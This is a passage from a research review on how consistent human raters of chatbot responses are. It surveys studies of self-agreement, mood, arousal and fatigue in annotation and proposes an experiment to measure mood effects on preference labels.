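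These correlations are low, but for 220 of the 250 texts, one person's original score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those scores were probably unusual even for the person who gave them, perhaps because of a misreading, and we would expect that person's second score to be closer to their usual answer. This would explain why the two raters' second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than either rater's did with their own earlier scores. Raters would probably have agreed with themselves more on ordinary texts. Abercrombie and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the disagreement they selected for came from different people.

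The same person can also be consistent about one aspect of a text and inconsistent about another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's causal role. Months later, the reader divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The new labels followed much the same sequence of roles, but the sequence started a step earlier or later. This is only an illustration, with one reader and three myths, but it is a reason not to treat every changed label as random.

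### Longer gaps

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers rate the sentiment of words and short phrases from −4 to 4. When the same workers rated 180 of these terms again, they changed 37% of their ratings, and changes were more common when more time had passed between the two ratings.

Most of the changes were small. When workers changed a rating, they moved it by 1.27 points on average, or about 0.5 points across all the repeated ratings. They changed ratings of single words more often than ratings of phrases, but the changes for phrases were slightly larger. For 12 of the 90 phrases, the average difference was at least two points.

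Abercrombie and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2010) found the same pattern over gaps of up to a month when people matched words in a sentence to words in its translation. This task doesn't usually depend on changing tastes, so the raters had perhaps forgotten how they handled difficult cases the first time.

Raters change some answers even within a session. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Each person saw three of the pairs again at least 12 items later, with the order of the responses reversed. Of the 24 repeated ratings, 16 matched the first rating for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning.

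None of those ratings changed by more than one point, whereas two different people were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. The raters' views probably changed little in a few minutes, so most of the changes presumably came from uncertainty about which of two neighbouring numbers to choose. Some raters may also have remembered their first answer.

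The effect of the gap disappears if we line up different studies:

| Study | Judgment | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Similarity of two responses, five points | Same session | 67% to 79% identical |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Sentiment of a term, nine points | Minutes to days | 63% identical |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred response | Three days | 68.0% same side |
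| Du | Preferred response, simple choice | One week | 0.73 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Two or three labels | Two weeks | 74.2% identical |

Some of the highest self-agreement in the table comes from the tasks with the longest gaps between ratings, but this doesn't mean that raters become more consistent with time, because the tasks also differ in other ways. A nine-point scale gives raters many more ways to change an answer than a choice between two labels, and some items are harder to judge than others. Only a study that varies the gap while keeping the task the same can measure the gap's effect, and no such study seems to exist for preference labels.

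Published self-agreement figures for language data probably overstate how often a rater would give the same answer on another day, because most come from repeats collected soon after the original ratings. In most of the papers in Abercrombie and colleagues' review where the gap was clear, raters repeated the task in the same session, although in a few the gap was as long as a year. More than half of all the papers reviewed were about machine translation. Researchers who gave a reason for collecting repeats usually cited quality control.

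### Professionals and gamblers

People who judge things for a living are inconsistent too. Abercrombie and colleagues cite Robert Ashton's 2000 review of research on repeated professional judgments, along with studies of wine judges and software developers. Robert Hodgson (2008) gave wine judges at a US competition three samples from the same bottle, and only about 10% of the judges kept their scores within a single medal category. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) found that software developers' two estimates of the work needed for the same task differed by 71% on average.

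We can't convert these results into a self-agreement rate for preference labels, because the scales are too different. The results do suggest that hiring experts wouldn't be enough to remove within-rater variability.

Choosing between gambles is closer to comparing chatbot responses, since people pick one of two options and there is often no correct answer. In economics experiments, people typically reverse between a fifth and a third of their choices when they see the same two gambles again. This is similar to the rate for chatbot responses, even though a gamble is only a short list of prizes and probabilities and is harder to misread than two long responses. Misreading therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the changes in preference labels, although experimenters often choose gambles that are close in value, which makes reversals more common.

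### Agreement with other people

Researchers usually judge the quality of preference data by agreement between raters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found 71.4% agreement between experts across 5,651 comparisons of AI-written research reports, with three experts per comparison.

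The 68.0% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is lower than the 72.6% agreement between OpenAI's contractors. If raters' usual answers stay the same and their two judgments are independent, raters judging the same items must, on average, agree with themselves at least as often as with each other. Under those conditions, the lower self-agreement here must come from differences in the items, people and procedures.

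OpenAI's contractors worked from shared instructions, whereas the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would rather receive. Anthropic's crowdworkers largely set their own standards, and the company's figure compares two quite different groups. The self-agreement figure also includes any changes in the participants' views over three days, while two people can disagree about an item even if they rate it at the same time.

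The option to declare a tie makes agreement rates especially hard to compare. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Without a tie option, many of those disagreements would have become agreements, even if the raters' opinions of the answers had stayed the same.

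Comparing self-agreement with agreement between raters is more informative within a single study. For offensive language, Abercrombie and colleagues found 74.4% self-agreement and 68.3% agreement between raters. If the raters were equally consistent, their usual answers would have differed on only about one item in eight, although their recorded labels differed on almost a third. Most of the apparent disagreement would then come from raters departing from their own usual answers.

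The translation comparisons that Kreutzer and colleagues collected show a much wider gap, with an alpha of 0.51 within raters and 0.24 between them. Lasting differences between people seem to matter more in this dataset, so we can't assume that within-rater inconsistency explains the same share of disagreement in every dataset.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* attributes most of its model's remaining errors to genuinely ambiguous comparisons, because the experts disagreed about 29% of the time. That could be right, but the experts might also have had different tastes or given answers they would have changed a week later.

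### Why the answers change

Even with repeated labels, we can't infer the cause of a change from how often it happens. The 24 changed answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could reflect any mixture of wrong clicks, skimming, mood and changes in what the participants wanted.

Neither that study nor Du's tested whether a rater's mood, tiredness or attention predicted which answers changed. Du tracked how quickly label quality declined during long sessions, but did not connect this to the one-week repeats.

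Gailit and colleagues came closest to investigating the cause, by interviewing their two raters after the second round. One thought that reading several subjective texts in a row had made the next one seem more objective. One also suggested that working from home rather than in a laboratory might have slightly changed the scores. These are reasonable guesses, but people often don't know what influenced their judgments, and the researchers didn't design the study to test either explanation.

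## How do mood and arousal change judgments of a text?

People tend to score a text somewhat higher in a good mood than in a bad one. In the few clearest experiments, the gap is around half a standard deviation, though one found almost no gap. Participants scored student essays or a short piece of philosophy, one text at a time. No experiment seems to have had the same person choose between the same two chatbot responses in different moods, so we can only estimate indirectly how much mood changes preference labels.

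Psychologists have proposed three main ways mood could affect a judgment. Some of these would change a rater's scores without changing which response the rater prefers.

### Mood as information about the text

Suppose a rater has to judge how good a chatbot's answer about mortgages is. Checking its accuracy, clarity and completeness takes effort, so the rater goes by how they feel about the answer, which is easier. If they had an argument at breakfast, some of that feeling comes from the argument. They can't easily tell which part, so they treat the whole feeling as a reaction to the answer and rate it lower.

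Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this idea in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) by asking people how satisfied they were with their lives. In one experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail before answering. In the other, interviewers questioned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in better moods said they were more satisfied. Bad moods had less effect when participants had another explanation for the mood, for example when the interviewer had begun by mentioning the weather.

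This theory predicts that a rater will give every text lower scores on a bad day, especially on vague criteria such as overall quality. It also predicts that the effect will weaken if the rater notices where the mood came from. Asking raters about their mood at the start of a session may therefore reduce the effect a researcher wants to measure.

### Matching thoughts

Mood can also affect judgments through memory. People recall unpleasant memories more easily in a bad mood and pleasant ones more easily in a good mood. A chatbot's advice to "speak to a professional" might remind a cheerful rater of a helpful doctor and a gloomy one of a call centre that fobbed them off. The cheerful rater would then see the advice as responsible, while the gloomy rater would see it as evasive.

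Joseph Forgas combined this mechanism with the previous one in his affect infusion model (1995). In the model, people who judge quickly use their feelings as a shortcut. People who think for longer build the judgment out of memories and associations, so thoughts that match their mood have more chances to influence it. Mood should matter least when people simply recall an opinion they already hold, or when they are aiming for a particular conclusion.

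If the model is right, asking raters to think harder would not necessarily protect their judgments from mood, and might even make the problem worse for long or ambiguous responses, which leave more to interpret than a simple factual answer does.

### Careful reading

A person's mood may also change how closely they read. *She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) describes a theory by Herbert Bless and Klaus Fiedler in which a bad mood acts as a warning that something needs attention, so people examine the details in front of them. Under this theory, a good mood signals that all is well, so people rely more on what they already believe.

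A cheerful rater might therefore rely on shortcuts such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone, while a gloomy one might notice factual errors such as a wrong date. If so, labels from raters in a bad mood could be harsher but more accurate.

Psychologists disagree about how general this pattern is. Duane Wegener, Richard Petty and Stephen Smith argued in 1995 that a good mood can increase scrutiny as well as reduce it. *Affective Ingredients*, a review of how feelings alter thinking, suggests that the same feeling may convey different information in different contexts. Results from essays may therefore not apply to chatbot responses.

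### What a comparison cancels out

We can use a simple formula to see which of these effects would change a preference label. Let m be the rater's mood, with 0 for their usual mood and positive values for a better one. The score they give response A is then:

s_A = u_A + m × (c + b × x_A)

Here u_A is the score they would give in their usual mood, and c is how much a better mood raises every score. The feature x_A could be anything about the response, such as its warmth, and b is how much mood changes the rater's liking for that feature. Subtracting the equivalent formula for response B gives:

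s_A − s_B = (u_A − u_B) + m × b × (x_A − x_B)

When a rater judges both responses in the same mood, their general generosity, c, cancels out. Mood then shifts their preference only if it changes how much they value something that differs between the two responses.

Mood as information probably contributes mostly to c, though a rater could also blame their bad mood on the response they were reading when they noticed it. Matching thoughts could contribute to b, because some responses are more open to interpretation than others. Changes in how carefully people read should act mainly through b, since they alter the weight of particular features. Experimental evidence that people give higher scores in a good mood is therefore relevant to datasets of single scores, but may be of little use for understanding comparisons.

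### Teachers grading essays

In two studies by Marc Brackett and colleagues (2013), the first with 89 student teachers and the second with 56 working teachers, participants recalled a positive or negative experience and then graded an essay by a middle school student. Participants in a good mood tended to give the same essay higher marks.

Later descriptions differ on how widespread the effect was. Schwab (2022), in *Faculty and Teacher Emotions in Different Contexts*, reports that the students' marks differed only for creativity, whereas the teachers' marks differed for creativity, spelling and punctuation, and overall performance. Rodríguez-Corrales, Cabello and colleagues (2017), in *La influencia de las emociones del profesorado no universitario en la evaluación*, report that both groups gave higher marks for creativity, spelling and overall performance. By both accounts, mood seems to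 have influenced how even experienced teachers marked spelling, which should leave less room for opinion than creativity does.

An older study provides contrary evidence. Townsend and colleagues (1989) had university students watch a film to alter their mood and then grade several short essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. Schwab reports that the film had little effect on grades, and that students in a bad mood unexpectedly gave the first essay better grades than students in a good mood did. The induced moods wore off quickly, particularly the bad one. The moods Brackett and colleagues induced also faded, so a mood induced at the start of a long labelling session probably wouldn't last through it.

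Rodríguez-Corrales and colleagues tested how specific emotions affected scoring by 200 Spanish teachers. Each teacher watched one of four film clips lasting two and a half to three minutes. The clips were a comic scene from *When Harry Met Sally*, a boxer dying in front of his young son in *The Champ*, police shooting at children in *Cry Freedom*, and a neutral film of coloured bars. The teachers then scored a 141-word student text on eight criteria.

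| Criterion | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Neutral | Joy minus anger, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 6.22 | 5.52 | 5.22 | 6.34 | 0.57 |
| Imaginative | 6.44 | 5.86 | 5.46 | 6.20 | 0.59 |
| Original | 6.14 | 5.30 | 5.18 | 5.96 | 0.56 |
| Emotive | 5.66 | 5.24 | 4.42 | 5.16 | 0.60 |
| Clear | 4.54 | 3.88 | 3.76 | 4.56 | 0.40 |
| Beautiful | 5.80 | 5.54 | 5.18 | 5.86 | 0.32 |
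| Coherent | 4.96 | 4.64 | 4.66 | 4.94 | 0.17 |
| Descriptive | 7.16 | 7.00 | 7.30 | 7.02 | −0.13 |

The four groups differed significantly on the first four criteria in the table. The anger clip appears to have lowered some scores, but there is little sign that joy raised them, since the joyful teachers' scores did not differ significantly from the neutral group's on any criterion. Rodríguez-Corrales and colleagues conclude that joy led to higher scores than either sadness or anger, but in their follow-up tests joy differed significantly only from anger.

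Even this conclusion depends mostly on creativity, the only one of the eight criteria whose result would survive a standard correction for multiple tests. The results also do not fit neatly with the idea of mood as information, which predicts that mood affects vague criteria more than concrete ones, since "clear" moved by 0.40 standard deviations and "beautiful" by only 0.32.

### The philosopher's photograph

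Forgas's 2011 experiment is more informative about comparisons, because it tested whether mood changes how much an irrelevant detail influences ratings. He had 246 students write for up to ten minutes about a happy event, a sad event or, as a neutral task, the area where they lived. They then read a one-page philosophical essay by "Robin Taylor" in what they believed was an unrelated study. The essay came with a photograph of a middle-aged man in glasses for half the students and a young woman with frizzy hair for the other half. The students rated the essay on five scales, such as how interesting and convincing it was, and Forgas combined these ratings into one score.

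| Mood | With the man's photograph | With the woman's photograph | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.41 | 4.36 | 1.05 |
| Neutral | 4.88 | 4.23 | 0.65 |
| Bad | 3.76 | 4.12 | −0.36 |

Students in a neutral mood rated the essay 0.39 standard deviations higher when they thought the man had written it. A good mood widened this gap to 0.61 standard deviations. Among students in a bad mood, the gap was not statistically significant.

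Overall, the essay scored 4.93 in a good mood and 3.94 in a bad one, a difference of between 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations, depending on whether we calculate it from the test statistic or from the averages. A bad mood lowered the score by 1.65 points when the essay had the man's photograph, but by only 0.24 when it had the woman's. If mood affected only general generosity, both scores would have fallen by about the same amount.

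An effect like this could show up in preference labels. If students had compared two equally good essays, one with each photograph, presumably only those in a good mood would have chosen the man's more often. Chatbot responses have no author photographs, but other features, such as a bold heading above a weak argument, can impress a reader without making the answer better.

Forgas also timed a separate group of 40 people. Those in a good mood averaged 70 seconds reading and 52 seconds judging, compared with 87 and 68 for those in a bad mood. This fits the theory that people in a bad mood read more carefully. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who have just relived a sad event are slower because their minds keep returning to it.

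The results need replicating before anyone relies on them. The paper contains at least one numerical error, since it reports a statistical test with 265 degrees of freedom from 246 participants. All the students also read the same essay with one of two photographs, and different photographs might have produced a different pattern.

### Emotions that come from the text

The moods in these experiments came from outside the text. Schwab studied emotions that arise from the text itself by varying the handwriting. She asked 73 student teachers to grade two essays of similar quality, one in neat handwriting and the other in handwriting that was hard to read. She varied the order of the essays and which one was neatly written.

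The students enjoyed grading the neat essay about half a point more on a four-point scale, and felt about half a point less anger on another. They also graded it 0.32 points better on the German six-point scale, or about a third of a letter grade. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.61, so the true effect could be very small.

Schwab then estimated how much of the difference in grades each emotion accounted for. Enjoyment accounted for 0.26 points, anger for 0.44, and boredom, which the handwriting did not affect, for almost none. When she put all three emotions in one model, together they accounted for a significant part of the difference, but no single emotion did. These data therefore don't show whether anger matters more than enjoyment.

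The evidence linking emotions to grades is also weaker than the evidence linking handwriting to grades. Schwab controlled the handwriting but not the emotions, and the students reported their feelings after deciding on a grade. Someone who had just given a poor grade may have remembered the essay as more annoying. The estimate for anger is larger than the entire difference in grades, so we shouldn't take the sizes of these estimates too literally.

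An examiner's irritation at bad handwriting is clearly a source of bias. It's less clear that a rater of chatbot responses should ignore their irritation at something like a dense block of text with no paragraph breaks, since users would find it annoying too.

### Arousal

Most mood experiments compare pleasant feelings with unpleasant ones, with little attention to arousal. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger usually involves more arousal. The Spanish experiment included both emotions but does not show whether arousal affects scores. The anger and sadness groups' scores did not differ significantly on any criterion, and the anger clip evoked several emotions at once. On a scale from 0 to 8, teachers who watched it reported more sadness (6.52) and contempt (6.28) than anger (4.84). They also found it the most unpleasant of the four clips, so any effect could have come from its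 unpleasantness instead of from arousal.

Research on arousal itself mostly comes from aggression, advertising and memory. It suggests three possible effects on raters.

**Arousal can carry over from an earlier event**, which Dolf Zillmann called excitation transfer. A racing heart takes several minutes to settle, and people often forget what caused it before it does. They then attribute the remaining excitement to whatever is in front of them. In an experiment from the early 1970s, Zillmann and colleagues found that people who had been on an exercise bike retaliated more strongly against someone who had provoked them earlier. A rater who has just run for a bus might similarly find a mildly condescending answer infuriating. The effect should fade quickly, so it should influence ratings more at the start of a session than at the end.

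**Arousal can make evaluations more extreme.** Gerald Gorn, Michel Pham and Leo Sin (2001) found that when an advertisement had a clearly pleasant or unpleasant tone, arousal pushed people's evaluations further in that direction. When the tone was ambiguous, evaluations depended instead on whether people felt good or bad. Justin Storbeck and Gerald Clore (2008) suggest that arousal makes evaluations more extreme because people treat it as a sign of how important or urgent something is.

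This effect could make a rater more consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater repeats their choice 61% of the time when the two responses' scores differ by 1. If arousal multiplies the difference by 1.5, this rises to 70%. On a graded scale, an excited rater might choose "much better" instead of "slightly better", and a developer who gives more weight to firm preferences would then give too much weight to that rater's labels.

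**Arousal can narrow attention.** The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that aroused people take in fewer cues, and miss peripheral ones before central ones. An agitated rater might judge a long response by its opening paragraph and miss a useful warning at the end. This would favour responses that put their best material first, so it could shift ratings systematically.

All three predictions are guesses when applied to preference labels. To test them, a study would have to record more than whether the rater feels good or bad.

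### The moods of crowdworkers

Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) studied mood among people who do short online tasks for pay, a setting closer to how developers collect labels. In *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, they asked 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the cartoon character that matched their mood. About 74% chose a pleasant mood, 23% an unpleasant one and 3% a neutral one. Each worker then did one of four tasks through either an ordinary web page or one of two chat interfaces with different conversational styles.

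The paper's headline result, that workers in pleasant moods produced work of over 20% higher quality, is its best case, not the average. It comes from a task in which workers looked up a shop's star rating on Google Maps through a chat interface. Workers in pleasant moods got 68.2% right with one conversational style and 63.3% with the other, while workers in unpleasant moods got 46.3% and 43.1%.

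These comparisons are shaky. Each combination of task and interface had 50 workers, so if moods were evenly spread, only about 11 of them were in an unpleasant mood. The two results have p-values of 0.031 and 0.033, and neither would be significant after correcting for the eight comparisons between moods in the chat interfaces. Workers in unpleasant moods also got 76.1% right on the ordinary web page, better than workers in pleasant moods did with either chat interface. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people in an unpleasant mood may not want to chat.

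Of the tasks Qiu and colleagues studied, judging the sentiment of shop reviews is the most relevant to preference labelling, and they report no significant difference in accuracy between moods on that task. An earlier study by Mengdie Zhuang and Ujwal Gadiraju (2019) found that workers' moods affected how engaged they felt in an information-finding task, but did not find the same effect on their performance.

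Even a large and reliable difference would not show that mood caused it. Workers in Qiu and colleagues' study reported their mood before the task, so their results on that task could not have affected the mood they reported. But a worker who is good at these tasks probably earns more, and may be more cheerful as a result. A worker with slow internet may be both irritable and inaccurate. Some workers may also click on the first cheerful face they see and do the task just as carelessly.

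*Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* (2013) reports three experiments in which crowdworkers did better creative work after researchers primed them to feel happy, but workers who merely reported feeling happy did worse. Self-reports can therefore be misleading, and a company that used them to select cheerful workers could have ended up with poorer work.

The distribution of moods still suggests how many labels might come from people who feel bad. In Qiu and colleagues' sample, 23% of workers were in an unpleasant mood. If the same share of labels came from raters in that mood, and it shifted their preferences by 0.10, the formula from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would give an overall shift of about 2 percentage points. The 0.10 is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured this shift for preference labels.

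In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) proposes a system that scores the available annotators on past accuracy, current mood and fatigue, then gives each item to the one with the highest score. In one set of tests, this produced about 37% more correct labels than choosing by past accuracy alone.

These annotators were simulated, and Mortágua assumed that each one-point rise in mood on a ten-point scale increased their accuracy by 6% and each one-point fall reduced it by the same amount. She based this figure on studies of happiness and productivity, none of which involved labelling, but lowered it to be cautious. The system then predicted the annotators' performance using the same rule that generated it, so it was almost bound to do well, as Mortágua acknowledges.

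The test data were images and tables of numbers, including handwritten digits, wine quality and *Titanic* passengers. These have correct answers, so a cheerful annotator can be more accurate. It isn't obvious what 6% more accuracy would mean for a preference label, or whether a cheerful rater's preference is truer than a gloomy rater's.

### Do mood effects replicate?

The life-satisfaction experiments did much to establish the idea of mood as information, but later studies have found much weaker effects. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests of whether mood influences how people judge their lives and found that any effect was small. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared weather records with survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*, a review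 of well-being measurement, also describes the effects in later research as small.

Mood could still affect judgments of text. Most people have thought about their own lives before and can recall an opinion, and the affect infusion model predicts that mood has the least influence in that situation. A rater who sees a new chatbot response has no opinion to recall, so mood could matter more.

The record still gives reason to expect that the essay studies exaggerate their effects. Schwarz and Clore found clear effects with 61 and 84 participants, and some of the essay studies are about the same size. If Brackett and colleagues split their 56 teachers evenly, each group had 28. With groups that small, a difference has to be at least 0.54 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, a study of this size would detect it only about one time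 in five, and would overestimate it whenever it did.

The method used to change people's mood can also be a weak point. Zumbach and Funke (2014), in *Influences of mood on academic course evaluations*, relied on facial feedback, the idea that adopting an expression such as a smile changes how a person feels. Students filled in evaluation forms during lectures, in one study of 109 people and another of 64. Those in the positive condition rated several aspects of lecture quality more highly, but the researchers checked mood directly only in the smaller study.

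The evidence for facial feedback is mixed. In the best-known method, people hold a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. In 2016, a group of 17 laboratories failed to reproduce this method's effect on how funny people find cartoons. A larger international project in 2022 found that copying or deliberately forming a smile makes people slightly happier, but its evidence on the pen method was inconclusive. Zumbach and Funke's results may be correct, but these mixed findings make them weaker evidence about preference labels, which already differ from the lecture ratings they studied.

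### Testing preference labels directly

*Emotions in annotation* (2023) reviews how emotions might affect people who label data, including their reactions to particular words and scenes. It proposes an experiment to test several hypotheses but does not report results.

Most mood experiments compare different people in different moods. With random assignment, researchers can tell whether mood changed the average score, but not how many people would have changed their answers. The average could rise by half a point because everyone became slightly more generous or because a few people became much more generous. If a bad mood makes some people prefer blunt answers and others prefer kind ones, many labels could change while the average stays the same.

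Schwab's study is an exception, since each student graded in both conditions, but they never graded the same essay twice. To measure the effect of mood on within-rater variability, researchers would need to bring the same raters back to the same pairs of responses. A reasonable design would work as follows:

1. Each rater compares the same 30 pairs in four sessions, at least several days apart. The researchers choose pairs that differ in a known feature, such as warmth or length, and shuffle which response appears first.
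2. Before each session, the rater completes a writing task that appears to belong to another study. They write about a happy event before one session, a sad event before another and their neighbourhood before the remaining two. The researchers randomize the order.
3. Halfway through each session, the rater does a shorter version of the writing task, because induced moods fade.
4. At the end, the rater reports how pleasant and how aroused they feel. Asking earlier could draw their attention to the cause of the mood.

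The two neutral sessions are essential because raters reverse many labels even when nobody has altered their mood. If raters reversed 35% of their labels between the happy and sad sessions, we could not tell how much of that was due to mood without comparing it with the reversal rate between the two neutral sessions.

However, counting reversals is a poor way to detect the effect. Suppose A is the warmer response in every pair, and the rater's usual score difference is 1 in its favour. A good mood raises the difference to 1.5 and a bad mood lowers it to 0.5. The rater then chooses A 82% of the time in a good mood and 62% in a bad one. Yet they give the same answer in both moods 58% of the time, only slightly less than the 61% we would expect from two neutral sessions.

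These choices are already quite unpredictable, so a moderate push in one direction adds few extra reversals. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 80 comparisons in each mood if they counted choices of the warmer response, but about 4,500 repeated comparisons of each kind if they compared reversal rates. Both figures treat every comparison as independent, so a real study would need more, but the gap is large enough that counting choices is clearly the better method. Because reversals increase so little, a dataset's self-agreement could look almost normal even while mood was shifting its labels substantially.

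To estimate the effects of mood and arousal separately, researchers could use music or video clips chosen to be pleasant and calm, pleasant and exciting, unpleasant and calm, or unpleasant and exciting. This would take more sessions per rater than having raters write about a sad event, which would not separate the two effects.

Deliberately making people feel bad also raises an ethical question. Qiu and colleagues decided it would be wrong to do this to crowdworkers. Forgas did it with students and debriefed them afterwards to remove any lingering effects. A gentler option is to leave moods alone, have raters record how they feel after each session for several weeks, and compare each person's good and bad days. This removes stable differences between people, such as skill or a habit of clicking on cheerful faces. It does not separate mood from other things that come with a bad day, such as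 tiredness after four hours' sleep.

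## How do fatigue and inattention change judgments of a text?

Tiredness often comes with a bad mood, but it also builds up through work. Graders on long shifts score less accurately, and submissions near the end of a grading queue get lower marks. Showing that tiredness is the cause is harder, because other changes over a session can produce the same patterns. The best evidence on preference labels is about attention. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how 300 people read pairs of chatbot responses.

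### Four changes during a session

A rater who has been comparing responses for three hours may be tired, so concentrating takes more effort than it did at the start. They may also be bored, still able to concentrate but no longer wanting to. They have had practice, so they know the instructions and what to look for. Their standard may also have drifted so that, for example, they now treat small factual errors as serious when they forgave them at first.

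| Change | Speed | Severity | Consistency | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Slower, or faster if the rater cuts corners | No clear direction | Falls | Recovers |
| Boredom | Faster | No clear direction, but more default answers | Falls | Recovers, at least briefly |
| Practice | Faster, then levels off | Harsher if the rater spots more mistakes | Rises | Mostly stays |
| Drift | Little change | Moves in one direction | High within a session, lower between sessions | Mostly stays |

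These predictions follow from the definitions of the terms, and a real rater usually experiences several of the changes at once. Speed doesn't reliably show which change is happening, because raters speed up when they are practised, bored or cutting corners. Practice and tiredness can also offset each other, so a rater whose accuracy stays level for two hours may be learning and tiring at about the same rate.

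There is some evidence for the practice effect. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite several studies in which crowdworkers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per label dropped quickly and then levelled off. In their own analysis, they compared the first tweets that students labelled with the next ones, and discarded the rest to avoid the effects of fatigue. This is sensible for studying practice, but it means they couldn't see when fatigue begins to outweigh it.

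To detect drift, researchers need the same items scored at different times. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL test of English, has done this through trend scoring. Li and Brown (2013), in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*, describe how raters rescored a random sample of old responses when ETS reused a test. If the new scores are lower, the raters as a group have become stricter. Detecting drift in one rater would require that person to score the responses both times.

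If a rater becomes harsher or more lenient, the change cancels out when they compare two responses in the same condition, as with mood changes. The comparison is still affected if the rater becomes less consistent or starts to value different things, for example by increasingly preferring short responses.

### Signs of fatigue in annotation

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) documents in unusual detail how labels got worse over time. Three students, native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training batch, they worked through seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks. The labelling tool recorded the time of every label.

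Agreement between the students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes all five labels are equally likely by chance, so the figures mean two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

The students also began to give consecutive tweets the same label more often. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot" and treat it as a symptom of fatigue. Over the same period, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9.

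The researchers inferred fatigue from these patterns and never measured it. The run lengths are weaker evidence than they look, because some runs happen by chance. If a rater's labels are independent of each other, the average run is:

average run = 1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label and Σ means adding up over all the labels. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.62. The runs in the training batch were therefore slightly shorter than we would expect by chance, although that batch had only 65 tweets, and the later ones were somewhat longer.

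A student who labelled 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would have an average run of about 1.85 identical labels even while paying attention. The runs could have lengthened because the student's standard drifted and more tweets seemed neutral, or because later batches contained more tweets of one kind. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, where this kind of drift would appear.

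The timing also suggests that hurrying alone doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, which looks like an effect of practice, and agreement was stable then. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had levelled off. The students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

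Abdulmumin and colleagues found a much stronger link with how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet:

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that students who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and so read borderline cases in a similar way. Another possible explanation is that the students sometimes worked together. They labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, at 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, so they must have gone through parts of the batches at almost the same time. The tool hid their labels from each other, but they could have talked. If so, talking inflated the early agreement, and part of the later fall happened because the students went back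 to working independently.

The gaps were also longest in the later batches, when the students had tests, deadlines and exams to prepare for, so it is very hard to separate the effect of the gap from tiredness, drift or a lack of time. None of the students labelled the same tweet twice, so we don't know whether they also agreed less with themselves.

The other two annotation studies are less informative. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, conclude that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Their ten participants labelled chatbot conversations for 25 minutes in a spreadsheet and 25 minutes in a new labelling tool. Henley and Piorkowski asked about mental effort after each task to compare the tools, but report no measure of fatigue.

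Nobody labelled for more than 50 minutes, so the hour presumably includes the instructions and questionnaires. All ten participants also completed more labels in their second task than in their first, whichever tool they used first. We would expect this from practice, so the remark about fatigue is best treated as an impression.

Du, who compared three formats for preference labels, reports how much quality fell per hour during long sessions:

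| Format | Quality lost per hour | Seconds per example | Reported difficulty, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | 0.08 | 45.2 | 6.8 |
| Five-point scale | 0.06 | 52.8 | 7.2 |
| Support and opposition sliders | 0.03 | 38.1 | 5.4 |

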